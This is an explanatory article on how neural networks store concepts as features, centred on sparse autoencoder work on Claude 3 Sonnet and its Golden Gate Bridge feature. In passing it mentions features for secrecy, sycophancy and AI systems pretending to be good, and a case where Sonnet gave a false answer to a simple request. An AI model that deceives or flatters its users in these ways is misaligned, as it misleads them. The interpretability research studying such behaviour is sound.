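# Features as codes for concepts in neural networks: the Golden Gate Bridge and inner conflict features in Claude

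## What it means for a network to store a concept as a feature

In neural network research, a feature is a pattern in a network's internal numbers that represents a concept. The concept can be concrete, such as a particular bridge, or abstract, such as being torn between two loyalties. Features matter most in interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, because a network's raw numbers have no obvious meaning by themselves. The best-known examples come from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from it, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for inner conflict.

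### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Claude, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer, which turns each token into a long list of numbers and then revises the list in stages.

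The stages are layers of two kinds. An attention layer moves information from one token's list to another's, so the list for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and passes that sum through a simple function, typically one that turns negative values into zero or close to zero. The result is the neuron's activation, one number per token.

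*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the running list of numbers that connects a model's layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the list is the sum of the token's starting values and the earlier layers' outputs. The list is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones (Anthropic has not published the figure for Sonnet). An activation vector is the list a model computes for one token at one layer. People usually picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

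A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has, so their outputs have to share those dimensions. The individual numbers in the stream also have no special status, because an engineer could rotate the whole space, adjust every layer's weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically with different numbers in every position. Individual neurons do have special status, because the cut-off function applies to each neuron's total separately. It therefore makes little sense to look for the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge at position 4,012 of the residual stream, but looking for it in a single neuron might work.

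### One neuron, all neurons, or a few patterns

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) borrows an example from neuroscience that shows the options for storing a concept. A group of on-off neurons has to distinguish sixteen pictures of four shapes, each in four colours.

The simplest solution is a local code, with one neuron for the red triangle, one for the red square, and so on. This code is easy to read, but it takes sixteen neurons, and every new picture needs another neuron.

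A dense code can represent up to sixteen pictures with four neurons, since four on-off switches have sixteen settings. But no single neuron means anything on its own, and the code fails when two pictures appear together. Suppose the red triangle is 0011 and the blue square is 0101. Switching on every neuron that either picture needs gives 0111, which is the code for a third picture.

A sparse code sits between these. It has many patterns, but only a few are active at once. The sixteen pictures, for example, could be coded with four shape patterns and four colour patterns, with one of each active per picture. Each pattern can spread over many neurons, so the code is sparse in patterns even if most of the neurons are active.

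When Anthropic announced the feature work in May 2024, it said that each concept in Sonnet involved many neurons, each neuron helped represent many concepts, and a few active features could stand in for a long list of active neurons. Templeton and colleagues found that, on average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, from sets of up to 34 million. For the largest set, that is fewer than one in 100,000. The low figure is partly due to the method. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network whose training penalises it for using many features at once, so 300 is not a direct count of the concepts that Sonnet was representing.

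The main evidence against a purely local code is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues thought that cleanly interpretable neurons were rare in large language models. Other researchers challenged this view in 2026.

### Concepts as directions

If a concept is a pattern spread over many numbers, it needs a more exact description than "pattern". The linear representation hypothesis supplies one. It holds that a concept is a direction in activation space, and that the strength of the concept is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. Written out:

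activation vector = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction of length 1, and each a is a feature activation, the strength of that concept at that token. In a sparse code, nearly all the a's are zero. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, which would push an activation vector far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak", and perhaps along one for "Matterhorn".

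A concept can be read from the activation vector with a dot product, which multiplies the vector and the concept's direction number by number and adds up the results. A neuron computes the same kind of weighted sum, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept in one step if the concept is a direction, but would need more steps if it were not. This is Elhage and colleagues' main theoretical argument for the hypothesis. The hypothesis requires only the last step, from the strengths to the activation vector, to be a plain sum. The concept itself can be complex, and a network may need many layers to detect that a passage is about inner conflict.

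The idea goes back to work on word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language models assigned to whole words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that a relation between words often corresponds to a roughly constant offset between their vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen". In the same year, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, built a test of nearly 20,000 analogy questions, such as which word relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big". They answered this one by computing "biggest" minus "big" plus "small" and choosing the word whose vector was at the smallest angle to the result. In one comparison, the method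 that did best on questions about meaning gave exactly the right word 55% of the time.

These results are weaker than the "queen" example suggests. The search excluded the words in the question, which raises the score whenever one of those words is the nearest match. The scores also depend heavily on the test. One popular set of word vectors got 75% on earlier analogy tests and under 30% on a larger one, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) concluded that the standard test is flawed but that several sets of word vectors do encode regularities of this kind. The 2013 finding also differs from later uses of it, because "male to female" is a difference between two words, while the Golden Gate Bridge has no opposite to subtract.

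*Toy Models of Superposition* turned the idea into a general claim about neural networks, and most researchers now use the term in that sense. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the claim from a weak one. The strong version, that all of a network's features are directions, is false because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute. They propose that anyone making the claim should name the model, the place in the model, the concept and the texts used to check it. For Sonnet, the place is the residual stream halfway through the model.

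### Fitting more concepts than dimensions

A space with D dimensions has room for only D directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more than D concepts by using directions that are nearly at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with D. Using them causes interference, which means that when one concept is active, the dot products for other concepts differ slightly from zero.

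For example, a network can store three concepts in a plane by giving each a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two. The dot product of two different directions is then −0.5.

If a network writes only concept 1, at strength 2, the activation vector is twice the first direction. Taking its dot product with each of the three concept directions gives readings of 2, −1 and −1. The first reading is correct, and the other two are interference. Many neurons set negative values to zero, which would change the readings to 2, 0 and 0. This recovers the concept exactly, even though three concepts share two dimensions.

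If the network writes concepts 1 and 2 together, each at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Setting the negative reading to zero leaves 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both concepts read at half their true strength because each lowers the other's reading. If the network also writes concept 3 at strength 1, the three directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, which is indistinguishable from having no concept active. The scheme works only when few concepts are active at once.

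Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. Their toy networks compressed a list of made-up features into fewer dimensions and then rebuilt the list, setting any negative values to zero as the last step. One experiment had five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without the step that zeroes negative values never stored more features than they had dimensions. For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the triangle above. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real models too, but were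 much less sure that the shapes would.

The problem is far milder in real models than in a plane, because real models have thousands of dimensions. If we take two random directions of length 1 in D dimensions and rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's D coordinates add up to 1, and because the direction is random, each square has the same average, 1/D. The cosine therefore has a typical size of 1/√D, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. About half of these small errors are positive, so a cut at zero does not remove them, but subtracting a small constant before the cut removes nearly all of them when only one concept is active.

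The errors accumulate. If k other concepts are active at strength 1 and their directions are random, the errors partly cancel, and their total has a typical size of √(k/D). With D = 10,000, that is 0.1 for 100 active concepts, 0.17 for 300, and 0.5, or half the size of the signal, for 2,500. A trained network can have less interference than random directions would produce. In the toy models, features that tended to occur together usually ended up at right angles, where they did not interfere.

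Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions a network needs to store m features when at most k are active at once and a dot product must read each one to within a fixed error. A number proportional to k² log m is enough, and the network cannot use many fewer. Increasing m from a thousand to a million therefore only about doubles the dimensions needed, while doubling k about quadruples them.

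Requiring each concept to be readable with a single dot product increases the number of dimensions needed. In the plane, with concepts 1 and 2 active at unknown strengths a and b, the readings of 0.5 and 0.5 mean that a − b/2 = 0.5 and b − a/2 = 0.5. The only solution is a = b = 1, so the true strengths can be recovered, but not with one dot product per concept. Garg and colleagues note that with more elaborate decoding, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. They also show that the direction used to write a concept can differ from the direction used to read it. A concept's writing direction has to be nearly at right angles to the other concepts' reading directions, but two writing directions can be quite close together.

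### What "the network has a feature for X" can mean

To say that Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge could mean that a pattern appears in the network when the bridge comes up, that later layers use the pattern, or that the pattern is one of the network's own units. These three claims need different evidence, and the cases that follow test them one by one.

The easiest claim to establish is that a pattern appears with the concept. Researchers can test this by collecting texts and checking whether the pattern is active on those that involve the concept and inactive on the rest. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields think about representation, points out that this is a weak standard, by which a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Even this test depends on choosing the right concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small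 model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers tried to read the colour of each piece, black or white, from the model's activation vectors with a linear readout, and got only 62% to 75% right. When they instead tried to read whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

A pattern of activations can carry information about a concept, even in an easily readable form, without later layers using it. Lee and colleagues find that work on the linear representation hypothesis often conflates the presence of information with its use. Philosophers have also distinguished the two. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, under which activations must both carry information about a property and supply that information to the system for its task. Researchers test for use by changing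 the pattern while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as expected for that concept. Anthropic took such results as confirmation that Sonnet's features shape its behaviour and do not merely accompany certain inputs.

Forcing a pattern far above its normal strength shows that later layers respond to it, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary use. Removing the pattern while the model processes text that naturally produces it is a better test of that reliance.

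The claim that a feature is one of the network's own units is the hardest to support. The network may store something else, which the method for finding features has divided in a convenient way. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a true set of units would be unique and complete, and that its members would not break down into smaller parts. They doubt that sparse autoencoders find such a set. If a network stores three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder might learn those six features. A larger autoencoder trained on the same network has an incentive to learn nine combinations, such as "blue square", because it can then describe each picture with one active feature instead of two. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, Leask and colleagues found that a feature for Einstein broke down into parts that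 included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They prove that if activation vectors are sums of a few directions from a fixed set, and the concepts occur in enough combinations, then any smaller set that fits the vectors exactly must use at least twice as many features at once for some input. They also predict that autoencoders of different sizes should find many of the same features. In two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features from an autoencoder with roughly 4,000 features had a match in each of five larger autoencoders, the largest with 131,072 features. That is hard to explain if the features are only artefacts of the method. But roughly 30% lacked a match in at least one of the larger autoencoders, so finding a feature in one autoencoder does not show that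 it is a unit of the network.

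## How Anthropic found features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic published its paper on the Sonnet features on 21 May 2024, when the model was eleven weeks old and in commercial use. *Model deprecations* gives Sonnet's retirement date as 21 July 2025. The paper can look newer than it is because Templeton and colleagues did not post it to arXiv until May 2026. Sonnet was proprietary, so what we know about these features comes from Anthropic's own experiments.

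### The one-layer predecessor

The method had already worked on a very small model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied it to a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. One of its features responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active, and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. A second model, which differed only in its random starting weights, had a near copy of the feature (correlation 0.91). To check that the features reflected what the model had learned, and not just patterns in the text, they shuffled the model's weights and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of this dictionary's features responded to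 a single token, and they could make little sense of the others. When they replaced the MLP layer's activations with the 4,096-feature dictionary's version of them, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. But a one-layer model has only shallow concepts, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a model like Sonnet.

### Encoding and decoding an activation vector

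Dictionary learning is the old problem of finding a set of directions that can rebuild many vectors, using only a few directions for each. A sparse autoencoder is a fairly weak method for it. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because it can handle very large datasets, and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover concepts that the model itself can't pick out. An autoencoder's first layer is much like an MLP layer, so the model's next layer can probably pick out whatever the autoencoder can from an activation vector.

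The autoencoder for Sonnet takes as input the residual stream halfway through the model, where Templeton and colleagues expected to find abstract features. Training on the residual stream also takes less compute than training on an MLP layer's activations, because the residual stream has fewer values. And because the residual stream adds up the outputs of earlier layers, a feature that several of them each partly produce should appear whole there.

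The first step is to multiply all the activation vectors by one constant, chosen so that their average squared length equals D, the number of dimensions. This lets researchers use the same training settings on models of different sizes. The encoder then computes one number for each feature in the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the rescaled activation vector, and eᵢ is a list of D weights for feature i. Their dot product measures how far x extends along eᵢ. The bias bᵢ is a number that shifts the result up or down. ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns negative values into zero, so a negative bias removes faint interference by pushing it below zero.

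The decoder uses these numbers to rebuild the vector:

x̂ = c + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_F w_F

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, and F is the number of features in the dictionary. The decoder adds each wᵢ, a list of D numbers, in proportion to fᵢ, and it adds c, also a list of D numbers, for every token. Each feature therefore has a reading direction, that of eᵢ, and a writing direction, that of wᵢ. Researchers use "a feature's direction" to mean the writing direction.

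Training adjusts all the e's, b's and w's, and c, to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|w₁| + f₂|w₂| + … + f_F|w_F|)

The vertical bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features, and λ (lambda) sets how much it counts.

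If the penalty left out the lengths |wᵢ|, training could cut it in half without changing the reconstruction, by halving every f and doubling every w. Bricken and colleagues had prevented this by fixing every w at length 1. For Sonnet, the team let the lengths vary and included them in the penalty. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes this as probably the most important change since the one-layer work. After training, dividing each wᵢ by its length gives a direction dᵢ, and multiplying fᵢ by the same length gives the feature activation aᵢ. The reconstruction is then c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, the sum from the first section plus a constant.

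Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. It receives only activation vectors, and people work out afterwards what the features respond to.

### The loss for one and two concepts

The first section described three concepts whose directions lie in one plane, each with length 1 and at 120 degrees to the other two. Suppose an autoencoder has learned exactly these directions, uses them for both encoding and decoding, and has no biases. This example sets λ to 0.1 and omits the rescaling.

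If only concept 1 is present, at strength 2, the encoder outputs 2, 0 and 0. The decoder rebuilds the vector exactly, so the squared error is zero. The penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the loss is also 0.2.

If concepts 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the encoder's outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The reconstruction points in the same direction as the original vector, which has length 1, but is half as long, so the squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. The penalty is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.1, which makes the loss 0.35. Outputs of 1, 1 and 0 would have rebuilt the vector exactly, for a loss of 0.2. Doubling the encoder's weights would produce these outputs, but it would also raise the output for the single concept from 2 to 4.

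The penalty also makes the activations too small. With concept 1 alone at strength 2, lowering the output from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the squared error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so the loss falls to 0.1975. In general, when one feature is active by itself, the loss is lowest if its activation is λ/2 below its true strength, or zero if the true strength is less than λ/2. Templeton and colleagues used a λ of 5, so leaving out a concept with a strength below 2.5 would give a lower loss than including it. (For comparison, a typical activation vector with 10,000 dimensions has a length of about 100 after rescaling.) They thought this problem, known as shrinkage, significantly harmed their results. A month later, Anthropic confirmed that two newer designs had a clearly better balance between sparsity and error. One of them, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest activations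 and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty on their size.

A fourth direction, halfway between the first two, would reduce the loss for the pair further. In this plane it equals the sum of the first two, so one feature with an activation of 1 would reconstruct the pair with a loss of 0.1. Training favors the "blue square" features in the first section because they reduce the loss in this way.

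### Three dictionaries

The team trained three dictionaries on Sonnet:

| Dictionary | Features | Dead features | Live features, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

All three dictionaries averaged fewer than 300 active features per token. They explained at least 65% of the variance in activation vectors from token to token, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

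Anthropic counted a feature as dead if it was not active on any of 10 million tokens. A working feature for something that comes up once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead, but most of the dead features are probably wasted capacity. In Anthropic's smaller experiments in April 2024, less than 1% of features were dead, so the problem became much worse with size.

Training a dictionary of this size takes so much computation that the team could not find good settings by trial and error. The computation is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger dictionary gets fewer training steps. The team tried many combinations at smaller scales and fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict results at larger scales. Each doubling of computation reduced the loss by roughly the same percentage,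 and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these trends to decide how long to train the 34M dictionary. According to Anthropic, finding all of the model's features this way would take far more computation than training the model did.

The scaling laws predict the loss, but the team wanted features that people can understand, and nobody has a formula for that. Templeton and colleagues used the loss as a stand-in because dictionaries with a low loss at λ = 5 tended to have interpretable features. They had little confidence that this was the best choice. The researchers choose λ, and it strongly affects the number of active features, as Anthropic's April tests on a four-layer model show. With 131,072 features and a λ of 2, about 82 features were active per token and the normalised error was about 10%. At a λ of 5, these figures were 33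 features and 16%, and at 10 they were 9 features and 25%.

The loss also doesn't measure whether later layers use the directions in the dictionary. Anthropic ran a preliminary check in April, again with a four-layer model. It set active features to zero or doubled them, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. These changes worsened predictions more than other changes of the same size did. This is evidence that dictionary directions affect a model's predictions more than arbitrary ones, though it does not show that each feature has the effect its label suggests.

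All the training data was text similar to part of what Sonnet had learned from. It included no images, although Sonnet can process them, and no conversations in the format that Sonnet uses with its users. Although the activation vectors came from the finished model, after its training as an assistant, a concept that comes up mainly in chats with users could easily be missing from the dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues listed this as a limitation, but they were somewhat reassured that many features responded to images anyway.

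### Finding one feature among millions

The features come without names. The one for the Golden Gate Bridge is number 31,164,353 in the dictionary of about 34 million features, which is too many for anyone to read through.

The team usually gave Sonnet a short text about a concept and looked at which features were most active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active on the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. Because one short text activates several features, a person has to look at each to see which one fits the concept.

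For many concepts, the most active features respond to punctuation, grammar or particular words in the text. The team therefore used several texts about the same concept and kept only the features that were active on all of them. They often added texts without the concept and discarded any feature active on those. Sometimes they asked Claude to write the texts, for example about AI systems pretending to be good. Discarding features mattered most for images, because some features were strongly active on almost any image. After the team removed the features that were active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the top feature for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was the same one they had found with text.

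The team also found features by starting from one they already understood and looking at those whose directions formed the smallest angles with its own, since these usually had related meanings. For instance, a feature for Alcatraz is near the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

These searches can turn up features that have nothing to do with the model's answer. The most direct way to find the ones that matter is ablation, which means setting a feature to zero and running the model again. But that takes a separate run for every active feature on every token. Attribution is a faster estimate. Suppose we want to know why Sonnet prefers one next token to another. The model gives each possible token a score, and we can calculate how the gap between the two scores would respond to a small change in each number of the residual stream. This gives a list of D numbers, the gradient g. Then:

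attribution of feature i = aᵢ × (g · dᵢ)

The dot product is the effect of adding one unit of the feature's direction, and aᵢ is the number of units present. The formula is approximate because the effect on the scores is only roughly proportional to the size of the change. On two test prompts, attributions had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measured effects of ablation. The correlation was only 0.12 for activations, so a strongly active feature often has little effect on the scores.

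The team also used attribution to study refusals. When a user asks how to make methamphetamine and Sonnet's reply begins with "I", the next word is likely to be "cannot". The feature with the highest attribution for "cannot" is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

All of this goes much faster if each feature already has a short label, and Claude wrote most of the labels. To produce and test such labels, Bricken and colleagues had shown Claude examples of text with a feature's activation on each token and asked it to explain the feature. Claude then predicted the feature's activations on 540 other tokens from the explanation alone, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In a second test, Claude used the explanation to judge whether the feature makes a given next token more likely. It was right 74% of the time, compared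 with 50% for guessing. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to repeat the first test on random Sonnet features, which scored higher on average than neurons did.

A feature's label is a guess based on a limited number of examples. Templeton and colleagues warned that many features may stand for something narrower than the examples suggest, in which case they would stay inactive on plenty of text that fits their labels.

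### Comparison with steering vectors

Researchers can also find a direction for a concept without a dictionary. They collect some texts that contain the concept and some that do not, average the activation vectors of each group and subtract one average from the other. They often use the result for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. To steer with this vector, they add a multiple of it to the activations, whereas with a dictionary they can hold one feature at a chosen value.

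Templeton and colleagues compared the two methods in seven cases. They built each vector from the one or two examples they had used, or could have used, to find the feature. The two methods worked about equally well for a feature about gender bias and one about agreement. Only the feature changed the model's behaviour usefully in the other five cases, which were secrecy, sycophancy (excessive flattery), code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine.

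This result is weaker evidence for features than it seems. The team picked the seven cases because steering with the feature had already worked in them, so the comparison left out cases where it failed. They also adjusted the strength of each vector by hand and judged the outputs by eye. One or two examples are very few for this kind of subtraction, because the result also captures incidental differences between the texts, such as topic, length and tone, which tend to average out with more examples. Templeton and colleagues said that vectors from larger sets of examples might do as well as features or better.

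Larger sets of examples did reverse the result in other models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the subtraction method with 144 examples per concept, half of them containing the concept. It used two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and 500 concepts at each of four places in the models. A language model rated each steered answer on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The resulting vectors beat sparse autoencoder features at steering and at detecting whether a text contained the concept. Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept worked better for steering than any other method tested.

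Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the existing labels of the Gemma features, so a bad label could make a good feature look useless. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to fix this by choosing and labelling features using Stack Exchange posts, which users had already tagged by topic. They looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag but rarely on others, dropped those with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common method for retraining a model by adding a small number of weights, but still not as well as prompting.

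So some features are good for steering, and poor labels probably explain part of the AxBench result. But we can learn little about a typical feature from the 50 best matches, and researchers needed a large set of labelled texts to find them. One of the main attractions of a dictionary was that researchers could train it once and then search it with one or two examples, without needing such a set.

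A dictionary can also reveal concepts that nobody had thought to test. These benchmarks do not measure that advantage because they start from a list of concepts. For example, the team found the inner conflict feature while studying why Sonnet gave a false answer to a simple request. The feature was among those active just before the answer.

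## The Golden Gate Bridge feature: what activates it

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a good test of whether a pattern appears along with its concept, because people can usually agree on whether a text or picture includes the bridge. In the feature's identifier, 34M/31164353, the part before the slash is the dictionary and the part after it is the feature's position in that dictionary. The position has no meaning. Number 3 in the 1M dictionary responds to transit infrastructure such as trains, ferries and tunnels, but number 3 in the 34M dictionary is probably unrelated.

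### Strong activations

Templeton and colleagues first looked at the texts on which the feature was most active, and printed five of the top twenty. In one, a traveller wants to see the bridge before sunset. Another describes a park next to it, and a third is a scrap of dialogue about the fort underneath. All five contain the bridge's English name, so these examples alone can't show whether the feature responds to the bridge or only to that name.

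They also show only the extreme cases. To find out what happens at lower strengths, the team measured specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. This had been easy for the Arabic feature in the one-layer model, because a program can recognise Arabic letters. But a text can refer to the Golden Gate Bridge without naming it, so the team asked Claude 3 Opus to read the texts instead. Opus scored roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations, drawn from the dictionary's training data, on this scale:

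| Score | How the label relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature |
| 2 | It is loosely related to that text, or related to something near it |
| 1 | It is related only vaguely, or only to more distant parts of the passage |
| 0 | It has nothing to do with the passage |

Opus judged the strong activations to be highly consistent with the label, and essentially all of the strongest were references to the bridge. The researchers checked some of the scores by hand. Weaker activations scored lower, and their texts included other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. Strong activations are a small minority, so a token that activates the feature may well be about something else.

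The result applies to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, not to features in general. The team picked this feature and three others because their meanings were straightforward, which made the automatic scoring more reliable.

### Why the feature is weakly active on other landmarks

Templeton and colleagues suggested five explanations for the weak activations but did not test which is right. Activation strength may represent Sonnet's confidence, so an unnamed bridge in a story set in San Francisco would activate the feature only weakly. Strength may instead reflect how central an example is, with the bridge at the top of the scale and other San Francisco landmarks near the bottom. The weak activations could also be interference from other features, or the autoencoder may have failed to separate neighbouring features cleanly. Finally, the label may be slightly too narrow, and the feature may stand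 for something a little broader than the bridge.

Confidence that a passage is about the bridge poorly explains weak activations on passages plainly about another landmark, unless the feature also reflects how likely the bridge is to come up later. Interference and imperfect training would both make the weak activations a kind of noise. Interference would put that noise in Sonnet itself, where later layers have to handle it, while noise from imperfect training may exist only in the dictionary.

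The team was not very worried about the weak activations, because the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. They had also found that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity with little increase in reconstruction error. This doesn't show that the weak activations are meaningless, because removing an activation of strength a from an otherwise perfect reconstruction adds only a² to the squared error. A weak activation therefore barely affects the error even if it carries useful information.

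Researchers have since found the same pattern in other models. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that activated most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general. Another feature activated most strongly on text about the Space Shuttle. Its weaker activations included "shuttle" in a passage unrelated to space and "enterprise" in the name of an aircraft carrier that shares its name with a Space Shuttle. These two weak activations seem to come from a shared word rather than a related idea.

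A more drastic fix is to eliminate differences in activation strength. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders in which every feature is either fully on or fully off. The features were easier to interpret, but the reconstructions were worse, and more of the features were active extremely often and made no sense. When interpretability scores were adjusted for how often features were active, ordinary autoencoders scored slightly higher. Quirke and colleagues suggest that some mixing of meanings may be impossible to remove from a network's activations, so the messiness may not be a simple flaw in how dictionaries use weak activations.

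### Other languages and photographs

To check whether the feature depends on the English name, Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and deleted any English in parentheses. They averaged each feature's activation over the sentence, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average in all six languages.

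The bridge's names in these languages have little in common. The Chinese and Vietnamese names translate the words "golden gate", while the Greek name spells out how they sound in English. A feature that detected a particular spelling or sound could not have come first in all six. The sentences also mention San Francisco or the strait the bridge crosses, so features for those things could have come first instead.

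It was still an easy test, because the opening of an encyclopedia article names its subject and describes it plainly. The team called it a basic check. It doesn't show how the feature responds to, for example, a passing mention of the bridge in a Korean novel.

The photographs are stronger evidence in one respect. An autoencoder trained on text might pick up a direction that reflects some regularity in the text but has little importance for the model. It could not have learned from text alone that a picture of the bridge belongs in the same direction, so if a photograph activates the feature, Sonnet must compute similar activation vectors for the picture and the words.

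When the team searched with a picture of the bridge, this feature ranked first. The next two responded to descriptions of places and things in San Francisco and to the city's phone numbers, and the fourth to descriptions of landmarks and nature trails. These features also relate to the bridge, which makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke. But the team chose its images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, and did not report how often a photograph of the bridge failed to activate the feature.

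In the two tests, the feature responded to the bridge's name in several scripts and to a photograph of it, so it is not only a feature for the English phrase. This is about the strongest support this kind of evidence can give for calling the feature a code for the bridge itself.

### How often the feature misses the bridge

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a post introducing a public demo with the feature turned up, describes "a specific combination of neurons" that activates when the model encounters a mention or picture of the bridge. This claim is about sensitivity, or how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. Most of the evidence is about specificity, or how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. A feature can have one without the other. For example, suppose 1,000 passages mention the bridge, and a feature is active on 600 of them and on 20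 other passages. Its specificity is 600/620, or about 97%, but its sensitivity is 600/1,000, or 60%.

Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity because researchers can read the texts that activate the feature. To measure sensitivity, they need a representative sample of texts that involve the concept, including indirect mentions and unusual contexts. Texts that they or a model write for the test tend to be typical examples. A feature can also seem less sensitive than it is because its label is too broad. If a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" is really about visiting the bridge, it should not activate on a description of the bridge's steel cables.

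In July 2024, Anthropic tried to solve the sampling problem by searching ordinary text. For each of the four features in the specificity test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated how relevant the concept was to each snippet from 0 to 10. The researchers kept the snippets rated 9 or 10 and checked whether the feature was active anywhere in them. The search covered about 20 million tokens but found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to give a result, because the bridge is so rare in ordinary text.

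Each of the other three features was inactive on most of the snippets that involved its concept. The brain sciences feature was not active on any token of a passage that Claude had given a 10, about how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from growing back. The tourist attractions feature was inactive on a passage about Angkor Wat.

When a feature was inactive on an instance of its concept, another feature was often active there. One was active very close to the word "brain", where the brain sciences feature often was not. Another, for the history of tourist attractions, was active on every snippet with a high rating for that concept. Anthropic concluded that one feature's sensitivity is a poor guide to how well the whole dictionary captures a concept, since several features may represent it together. But the researchers could not account for every clear instance of a concept, even with groups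 of features.

The brain sciences feature misses most mentions of its subject, but the bridge feature may not. "Brain sciences" is a broad field with vague edges, while the bridge is a single object that usually appears under its own name, and I expect a narrower concept to be easier to cover. Nobody has published the share of bridge mentions that the feature catches.

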